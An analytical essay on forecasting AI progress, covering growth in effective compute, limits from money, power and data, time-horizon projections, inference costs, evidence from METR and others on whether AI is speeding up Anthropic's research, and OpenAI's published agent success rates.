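Loss is a poor unit for planning, and returns to compute look different when measured in hours of work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that the time horizon is roughly proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the effective compute. Returns still diminish, but if effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year, which matches the seven-month doubling time in METR's original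 paper.

### How fast each input is growing

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, divides the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, hardware performs about 1.5 times as many operations per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by just over eleven a year, which the report rounds down to ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reaches more than thirty by including a further threefold gain from improvements made after a model's main training, such as tool use and better prompting. Over three years, tenfold annual growth multiplies effective compute by 1,000, and thirtyfold growth multiplies it by 27,000.

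More recently, in November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI.

| Input | Growth per year | Range or caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 1.5× | about the same for six decades |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4–4.5× | 1.5–11.8× for 2022–2024 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3–6× | 2–37× in Whitfill and colleagues' estimate |
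| Methods applied after main training | 3× | Anthropic's informal estimate |
| Compute spending | 3–4× | OpenAI and Anthropic only |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | a single year |

Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of these. Whitfill and colleagues got their central estimate of 3.5-fold a year by subtracting what training compute explains from the growth in time horizons. This method counts anything else that raises horizons as better algorithms, and their estimate of the returns to compute comes from only two families of models. Their range of 2- to 37-fold reflects this.

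The multiplication is also misleading because it treats algorithms as independent of compute. One well-known improvement was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice, which put most of any extra compute into larger models, to the Chinchilla law, which recommends training on more text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the amount of compute this switch saves depends on the size of the training run. Researchers also need compute to test ideas for better algorithms, so algorithmic progress would probably slow if compute stopped growing.

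Reinforcement learning compute and inference compute have also become important inputs since reasoning models appeared. Reinforcement learning compute started very small and grew much faster than anything in the table. Inference compute is the number of operations a model uses each time it answers. A developer can spread the one-off cost of training over all its customers, but it has to pay for inference on every use.

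### What could run out

Money is the first resource to consider because it buys the others. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Three more years of fourfold annual growth would raise that to about $2.6 trillion a year. Few investors could pay for that in advance, so the money would have to come from customers.

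OpenAI has argued that more compute leads to more revenue. It published charts in which both roughly tripled each year, and described a cycle in which compute improves the models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue buys more compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubted that compute was driving the revenue. For three times the compute to produce three times the revenue year after year, revenue would have to stay almost exactly proportional to compute despite changes in training methods, competition and prices. He thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. This seems right, at least as an explanation of why the two curves match. If so, spending on compute can grow only as fast as customers' spending, and planners cannot assume that buying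 more compute will speed up that growth.

Even a developer with money may not be able to buy enough chips, because demand still exceeds supply. Production is growing fast, though. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips are more powerful, so the total compute shipped doubled, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s. These figures cover only one supplier in one quarter, which isn't enough to infer a yearly growth rate.

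Running a model requires more than raw computing speed. A chip must also hold the model and its working text in fast memory and exchange data quickly with other chips. By Epoch AI's calculation, which includes these factors, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. The fivefold range makes it hard to tell whether memory will be scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* nevertheless says a shortage is likely soon if trends continue, above all for agents working through long documents and histories. Access to the best models would become more expensive and ordinary users would move to smaller ones, though the models could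 keep improving during the shortage.

The arithmetic is harsher for electricity. The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026. If the largest site doubles every year, then after five years it needs

946 MW × 2⁵ ≈ 30,000 MW

or 30 gigawatts, roughly the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. Doubling would not even keep up with the past growth of training compute. If operations per watt improve 1.5-fold a year, as operations per dollar have, a site that doubles its power triples its compute. Quadrupling the compute would take 2.7 times the power each year, and about 128 gigawatts after five years. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, which avoids the need for one gigantic grid connection, but the total demand for power stays the same.

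Text is limited differently, because money cannot buy much more of it. In the Chinchilla law, a developer with a fixed amount of text D cannot get the loss below E + B/D^β, however large the model. If compute quadruples each year, the text must double each year, which means 32 times as much after five years. Kaplan and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in 2020. Far beyond the sizes they tested, their law for compute predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed, and they expected their predictions to fail before that point.

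Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage of human text fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves, in simulations or by acting in the real world. Reinforcement learning already does this when software can check the result. It is less clear what would replace human text in subjects where results can't be checked automatically, and the shortage could hold back progress in those subjects even while scores on coding benchmarks keep rising.

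Compute growth also depends on how long systems take to build. Whitfill and colleagues cite two Epoch AI analyses, one from 2024 on whether scaling can continue through 2030 and one from 2025 that forecast slower compute growth because lead times are increasing. For example, investors might pay for a system ten times larger than the last, but only after seeing what the last one can do. If each system takes a year to build, compute grows tenfold a year. If each takes two years, growth drops to 3.2-fold a year, and at three years it drops to 2.2-fold, even though the investors are just as willing to pay. To keep compute growing tenfold a year, they would have to order the next system before seeing what the current one can do.

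It is not obvious when any of these limits will take effect. Genewein and colleagues think effective compute could grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, citing investment in energy and gigawatt data centres, but they consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then. Because the inputs multiply, growth could slow even without an outright shortage. If spending stopped growing, the 2.5-fold factor would disappear, and compute would grow only as fast as hardware improves.

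### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built a model to estimate the effect. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the gain from better algorithms:

Y = F(A · C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use experimental compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent 1 − β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as A grows, and λ is the return to more experiments. While compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles within months at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the total, then

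growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of total compute

where γ is the exponent of about 0.45 mentioned earlier. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and the equation can hold through that period only if γ is constant too. So horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute goes from quadrupling to doubling every year, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale has halved, and the horizon's doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen.

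Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with the same algorithms, which separates the effect of compute from that of better methods. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a straight line on logarithmic axes explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little text. The trend flattened somewhat at the top. They call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive, which is fair because they tested only two model families and inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks.

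The forecast is based on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then grows more slowly.

- A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
- At 80% success, the same horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.
- If γ declines as compute grows, as the flattening suggests, even a one-week horizon at 50% arrives seven years late instead of two.

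The delays are longest for the hardest milestones because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. For the same reason, the model's dates depend on how far the trend has advanced when the slowdown begins, and the seven-month doubling time that the paper extrapolated is now out of date. With a doubling time of 131 days, AI models would reach the one-month horizon at 50% success in mid-2027, before compute growth is due to slow. A slowdown in 2028 would then mainly delay horizons of many months or years. But if compute growth fell more abruptly, from fourfold a year to the 1.5-fold that hardware alone provides, the model implies that the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about fifteen months.

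The faster trend also raises a problem for the theory. If horizon growth has sped up while training compute has kept growing about fourfold a year, horizon growth cannot simply be proportional to compute growth, and something else must have contributed. That might be AI labour, which the model excludes as a bottleneck, or algorithms that improve in bursts. Adding human researchers to the model as a second input makes little difference, lowering the effect of halved compute growth from 50% to about 45%. Ord's work on reasoning models points to another possible cause, and if he is right, part of the recent speed will not last.

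### The cost of longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model better than its predecessor at using a given number of words, and also teaches it to make good use of many more. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), separated the two effects for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taking the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model it was built from. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths of reasoning and measured how far below it the older model fell. That gap is the improvement at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from reasoning for longer.

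| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many words, and customers pay for those words every time they use the model. Ord examined only one model from one company, and he assumed which model was its predecessor. But if the true predecessor was better than the one he chose, longer reasoning would account for an even larger share of the improvement.

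Developers could avoid these running costs if more reinforcement learning improved models without lengthening their output. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that this is too expensive. OpenAI's chart for its first reasoning model, o1, showed that 100 times more inference compute raised its score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o3 fits this, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

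Ord compared this with ordinary training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Other estimates equate such a step with 1,000 times more inference compute. By his rule, the same gain from reinforcement learning would take a million times more training compute.

So far developers have been able to afford this because they began with almost no reinforcement learning. If it makes up 1% of training compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by about 9%. Once it equals the rest of training, another factor of ten multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further factor of ten raises the total almost tenfold. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company was using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the rest of training by July 2025. Ord estimated that developers had already scaled reinforcement learning about a million times while at most doubling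 the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five data centres of the same size, and then using five years of the world's electricity. The gains are therefore partly one-off, because a new input can grow a millionfold only once, when it starts tiny.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs last. The price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, as smaller models match larger ones and models reason more briefly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens (pieces of text) in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Given GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of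 about fivefold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite the same five- to tenfold range from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI concedes that the fall may slow and that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models, which are often more brittle in use.

Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000. Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. In a separate, much smaller-scale study of reinforcement learning, one algorithm had more than twice the slope of another. Developers had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was cheap, and they have probably improved their methods since. This is a good objection to the exact figure, but a weaker one to the point about the small starting base, because a better slope only postpones the expensive stage.

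Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* offers a different reply, that higher spending per task is a problem only if it rises faster than the human cost of the same work. A model uses more compute on an eight-hour job than on a one-hour job, just as a person would charge more for the longer job. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came at a roughly constant fraction of human cost, but this is a conjecture, since the charts in its essay use invented data to illustrate the idea.

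Ord forecasts a milder slowdown than his arithmetic might suggest. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, in February 2026, he expected only a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He saw room for two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning and thought compute scaling's contribution to progress might halve. He allowed that a new method could take over when the present ones run out. The continued exponential growth METR reported in November 2026 therefore does not contradict his forecast. He had also warned that heavier spending on inference might keep time horizons rising, because a test that ignores cost would hardly reveal the problem.

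The ratio of a model's cost to a person's cost, for tasks at the edge of the model's ability, would test the disagreement. If that ratio is stable from one model generation to the next, Redwood Research is right and the horizon trend is also a trend in useful work. If it is rising, planners should expect a delay between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it is worth using. At Epoch AI's rates, an ability that costs 100 times too much when it first appears becomes affordable two to three years later.

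## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI labour is one possible reason time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than training compute alone would explain. Developers use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so a better model can help them build its successor sooner. Doubling times will keep shrinking if this effect keeps strengthening, but a fixed doubling time remains the better guess if the effect is weak.

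### A loop with a brake

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine the extreme case, in which AI systems do all the work of AI research while the amount of hardware stays the same. Progress then has to come from software, which they define to include algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Better software makes the AI systems more productive at research, and they then improve the software further. But researchers make the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work, which slows this loop.

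The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms can describe both forces. With A for the quality of the software and R for research effort, it becomes

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

As before, λ is the return to extra effort and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. While people do the research, software eventually grows r = λ/β times as fast as effort. If r is 2, each doubling of effort eventually doubles the software twice.

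When AI systems do the research, better software lets the same chips run more of them. If effort rises in proportion to A, the equation turns into

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. With r at 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next two take 4.2 and 3.0 months. The formula implies infinitely many doublings within 20.5 months, so something outside the formula would have to slow growth before then. With r at 0.5, growth slows because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The loop produces ordinary exponential growth only when r is exactly 1.

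Eth and Davidson estimate whether r is above 1 by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. They conclude that software has probably improved faster, which would put r above 1, and that fully automated research could produce dramatically better systems within months.

Experiments complicate the condition because a fixed stock of chips can run only so many at once. Suppose effort depends equally on labour, L, and experiment compute, E, so that R = √(L · E). If only L grows with A, the exponent falls to λ/2 − β, and r must exceed 2 for growth to speed up. The historical estimate also looks less favourable, because experiment compute grew along with the number of researchers and accounts for some of the past improvement. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the compute needed for experiments and training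 runs. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as software improved, E would in effect grow with A as well, and the threshold would return to 1. One of the main uncertainties is whether small experiments can replace large ones.

Even a feedback loop too weak to cause runaway growth can speed up AI progress. If AI does the research and hardware keeps growing, an r below 1 gives steady software growth at r/(1−r) times the growth rate of hardware. At r = 0.5, software doubles as often as hardware does. A company planning for the next two or three years therefore needs to know how much AI is speeding up progress now, as well as whether growth will eventually run away.

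### METR's study of Anthropic

Only developers have the data to show whether AI is speeding up its own development, and Anthropic gave METR access to much of its own. METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to the blogger thezvi, who reprints long extracts, they could examine benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute by area, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

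METR found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which would put the old one at about 15.

The estimate includes three models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they finished training between July and October. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders working only from released models would have seen a smaller change.

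The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. If points near the top of the index represent smaller improvements than points lower down, the true acceleration is below 1.9. METR's team judged the acceleration to be "around twice" and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

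That judgement covers well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration might not extend to messy work, which neither a program nor a language model can easily grade. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text, gives other reasons the figure might be too high, including Anthropic's unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025. The figure might also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

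METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They tentatively guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it today, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, the rate would be 1.18, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.6 rather than 1.9.

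Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But it has changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as new information arrived, and has little confidence in its current view.

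Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The change in the AECI's slope is public, but most of the reasoning behind the 80% is not. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal for a question this important.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own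 analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the thresholds in its safety framework.

One of those thresholds is met when the pace of progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

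### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a three-step derivation to estimate this speedup at about tenfold. She took no part in METR's study and did not see the unredacted report.

Cotra separates software from training compute. Compute has not accelerated, so software has to supply all of the additional progress. If software supplied half of the earlier progress, its contribution has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, for the total to double from 1 to 2. If it supplied two-thirds, its contribution has to grow 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

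Next she separates labour (L) from experiments (E). She assumes they matter equally and combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, the standard economic formula in which output is a product of inputs raised to fixed powers. The pace of software progress is then proportional to √(L · E). If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the pace requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much.

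Cotra's last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labour that doubled the pace at the start is no longer enough several months later. She therefore raises the range of four to nine to a rough estimate of "maybe" ten, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

The tenfold figure describes speed. Cotra asks readers to imagine each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Having ten times as many people would not produce ten times as much useful work, because they would get in each other's way.

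The result depends heavily on the inputs to the first step. Suppose software supplied half of the earlier progress, overall progress is now 1.9 times as fast, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Relative to the earlier overall rate, compute still contributes 0.5 and software now contributes 1.4. AI accounts for 0.72 of that 1.4, so software would have contributed 0.68 without it. AI has therefore multiplied software progress by 2.1, and the labour multiplier is the square of that, about 4. The table shows the results for other inputs, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

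| Overall acceleration | Share due to AI | AI's effect on software progress | Labour multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 3.0× | 9 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 2.1× | 4 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.6× | 2.4 |

The estimate also depends on giving labour and experiments equal weight. If labour's exponent is 0.55 instead of 0.5, a threefold increase in software progress takes about seven times the labour. If experiments matter more than labour, it takes more than nine times. Experiment compute may also have grown faster than before, in which case spending explains some of the acceleration. Cotra's conclusion that researchers have sped up by more than the headline doubling holds under most of these changes, but her figure of ten holds only if nearly all of the acceleration is real and due to AI.

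### What the developers' own figures can show

Cotra supports her estimate with reports from Anthropic's employees. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Staff using Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier had reported half that, and the median in a company survey in March was 4 times.

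METR has repeatedly warned against relying on such answers. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) called the company's staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do now, but the trial shows how wrong such impressions can be.

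People can also correctly estimate how much faster AI makes them while misjudging how much it adds to the value of their work. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its May survey of AI use. Someone who uses AI to build a chart in five minutes instead of two hours has worked 24 times as fast, but if the chart wasn't worth two hours of work, AI has increased the value of their research by much less than a factor of 24.

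Code output is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa, the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, worked out what this implies for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. In a Cobb–Douglas function, their overall output then rises by

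8^0.5 = 2.8

The overall gain is close to a factor of 2.8 whether or not coding can replace other research work. If it cannot, researchers have moved most of their time to other tasks, and AI must be making the remaining coding more than 20 times as fast to produce that much code. If it can, they now spend nearly all their time coding, but each hour yields only about four times as much code as it would without AI.

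A bigger problem is that the code may be worth less than it used to be. People now write code they would never have written by hand, such as a web page showing how the parts of a project depend on each other. Developers in METR's trial also wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with AI as without. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 leaves 4.4. With that increase, researchers' output rises only about twofold in a version of his model where AI helps less with important code. Kwa's own best guess is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

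Kwa was writing about midsummer and Cotra about the autumn, so their figures need not match. But by Kwa's formula, a tenfold gain from coding alone would require researchers to produce 100 times as much code as before. If they produced 16 times as much, twice the spring figure, a tenfold gain would also require their other work, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting results, to go about six times as fast. Anthropic said in April that AI was speeding up engineering far more than research judgement, and in METR's November tests the models designed no useful new evaluations. The internal models would need to be much better at this other work for Cotra's figure to hold.

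Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude leads under human supervision. A September post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The rise shows that staff are handing over whole pieces of work, but the share does not measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come mostly from AI helping with work that people lead, which is also what the staff told METR.

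OpenAI defines its progress by milestones for what its systems can do. In *Research acceleration*, published in September, it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A system can reach these milestones before it speeds up research much, for instance if people have to spend a long time checking its work. Naam points out that OpenAI's measured horizon on its own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

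None of these figures directly measures research output. Kwa's method comes closest, because Kwa uses a quantity that Anthropic can count and states how it relates to research. Anthropic could improve the method considerably by publishing how its researchers now divide their time and how much of the new code they keep.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Anthropic's progress may also have accelerated because the company belatedly adopted a method that OpenAI already used. nostalgebraist (2024) raised this possibility in response to METR's report, in a November 2026 post in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. When growth in the best public ECI score roughly doubled in 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, almost all of the acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no change at the time, but their scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, a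 shift visible in the public index alone.

So each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both.

METR's public findings do not exclude this. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot explain how long it has lasted. OpenAI's history weakens that argument, since its faster pace began with a new training method and has continued for two years. The finding about training compute is also inconclusive. Ord showed that reinforcement learning started as such a small share of training compute that a developer could multiply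 it many times with little effect on the total. METR saw Anthropic's training compute broken down by area and may have checked for this, but it has not published such an analysis.

OpenAI also has capable research agents, so if such agents were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI's progress should have accelerated a second time. But since August 2025, OpenAI's own version of the index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's index has for the best models since 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the companies use different indices, and Anthropic may have better agents or use them more. It still favours the view that much of Anthropic's acceleration was a delayed version of OpenAI's.

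A single large model could produce a similar pattern. dprkay expected Mythos, which is larger than Anthropic's earlier models, to have caused a jump in the scores, followed by a moderate acceleration from using it inside the company. After redrawing METR's graph, dprkay found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the points quite well, but a jump alone does not. With so few models, the choice between one steep line and a jump followed by a less steep line depends heavily on which models an analyst leaves out, and dprkay left out the smaller Sonnet models.

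Catching up and help from AI can both be part of the explanation. METR believes that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. There is good public evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but much weaker evidence that AI is the main cause. Anyone who accepts the 80% is mostly trusting METR.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The strongest doubts about runaway growth predate METR's study. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (27 September), Naam (2026) accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself but estimated that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argued that large gains in measured AI ability bring much smaller gains in research, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing.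 He acknowledged that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and called for better data.

Naam also argued that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's findings make that claim hard to defend for Anthropic, whatever the cause, though the public data for the field as a whole still fit a steady pace since 2024. His other arguments do not depend on the claim. In a later essay, he explains that he uses little data from Anthropic because it has published nothing as detailed as OpenAI has. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from people looking at different companies.

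Naam and Cotra reach different conclusions, but both expect ideas to become harder to find, and both think AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the pace of progress steady. In the equation above, a one-time tenfold increase in labour immediately raises the growth rate of software. As A rises, the same labour achieves less, and growth drifts back towards its old rate. The pace of progress could therefore double over one year even if the loop cannot sustain itself. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could follow within a year depends on the assumption that each improvement in AI will speed up researchers by more than enough to offset the harder problems. She calls this extrapolation naive, and the study of Anthropic does not establish it.

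Anthropic's index, the AECI, could show whether faster research is outpacing the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. By Cotra's weights, if researchers' speed doubled again, software progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. The AECI would then rise by about 38 points a year instead of 29, provided ideas became no harder to find. If researchers did speed up that much and the index still rose by 29, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would have cancelled the whole gain.

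## How capability gains show up in real work

AI agents are models that carry out a job in many steps, running code and reading the output. Unlike benchmark tasks, the work that researchers at AI companies give them includes vague requests and jobs that depend on a colleague's half-finished code. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing how often its agents succeed at this work, and Google soon did the same with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

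### How OpenAI counts success

OpenAI published the first figures on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026). They cover requests to coding agents from the company's research organisation, which includes managers and infrastructure engineers as well as scientists. An AI classifier looked for evidence of each task's outcome, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

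Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people often had to help. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

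Success varies more with the kind of task than with its length. Three of the success rates below come from OpenAI's introduction, and the other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Kind of task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
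| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

The success rate falls by 11 percentage points from the shorter range to the longer one, and by 54 points from monitoring a training run to writing code for the systems that serve models. It varies less across broader categories. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks between August and October, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks.

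OpenAI's way of judging success probably overstates how well the agents do somewhat. Tasks with a clear outcome resemble benchmark tasks, and agents are likely to do better on them than on the tasks with uncertain outcomes that OpenAI excluded in September. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people need a lot of effort to correct. If a classifier misses such a mistake, it will record the task as a success.

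### From success rates to time horizons

METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. Treat each range as a single length, using its geometric mean, so that tasks of two to four hours count as 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours count as 5.7. The formula has two unknowns, the 50% horizon h and the steepness β, and two success rates are just enough to find them. Taking the log-odds of each success rate p gives

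β · (log h − log t) = log(p / (1 − p))

For October, the log-odds are −0.16 at 2.8 hours and −0.62 at 5.7 hours. Dividing the difference of 0.46 by log 2 gives a β of 0.66, and the 50% horizon, h, is 2.2 hours. For March, β is 1.0 and h is 51 minutes. The horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is close to the doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) that METR measured on its benchmark.

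The 80% horizon, however, rose only from 13 minutes to 16, a rate at which it would take nineteen months to double. The curve of success rate against task length became flatter between March and October because success on the longer tasks rose by a larger factor than success on the shorter ones. When the curve is flat, tasks must be much shorter before the success rate reaches 80%.

The 80% horizon is therefore sensitive to small changes in the October rate for the longer tasks. If that rate had been 38% instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of about 7 minutes, and at 32% it would give 28 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.0 and 2.4 hours. The 50% horizon is near the task lengths these rates cover, but the 80% horizon is accurate only if the curve keeps its shape down to much shorter tasks.

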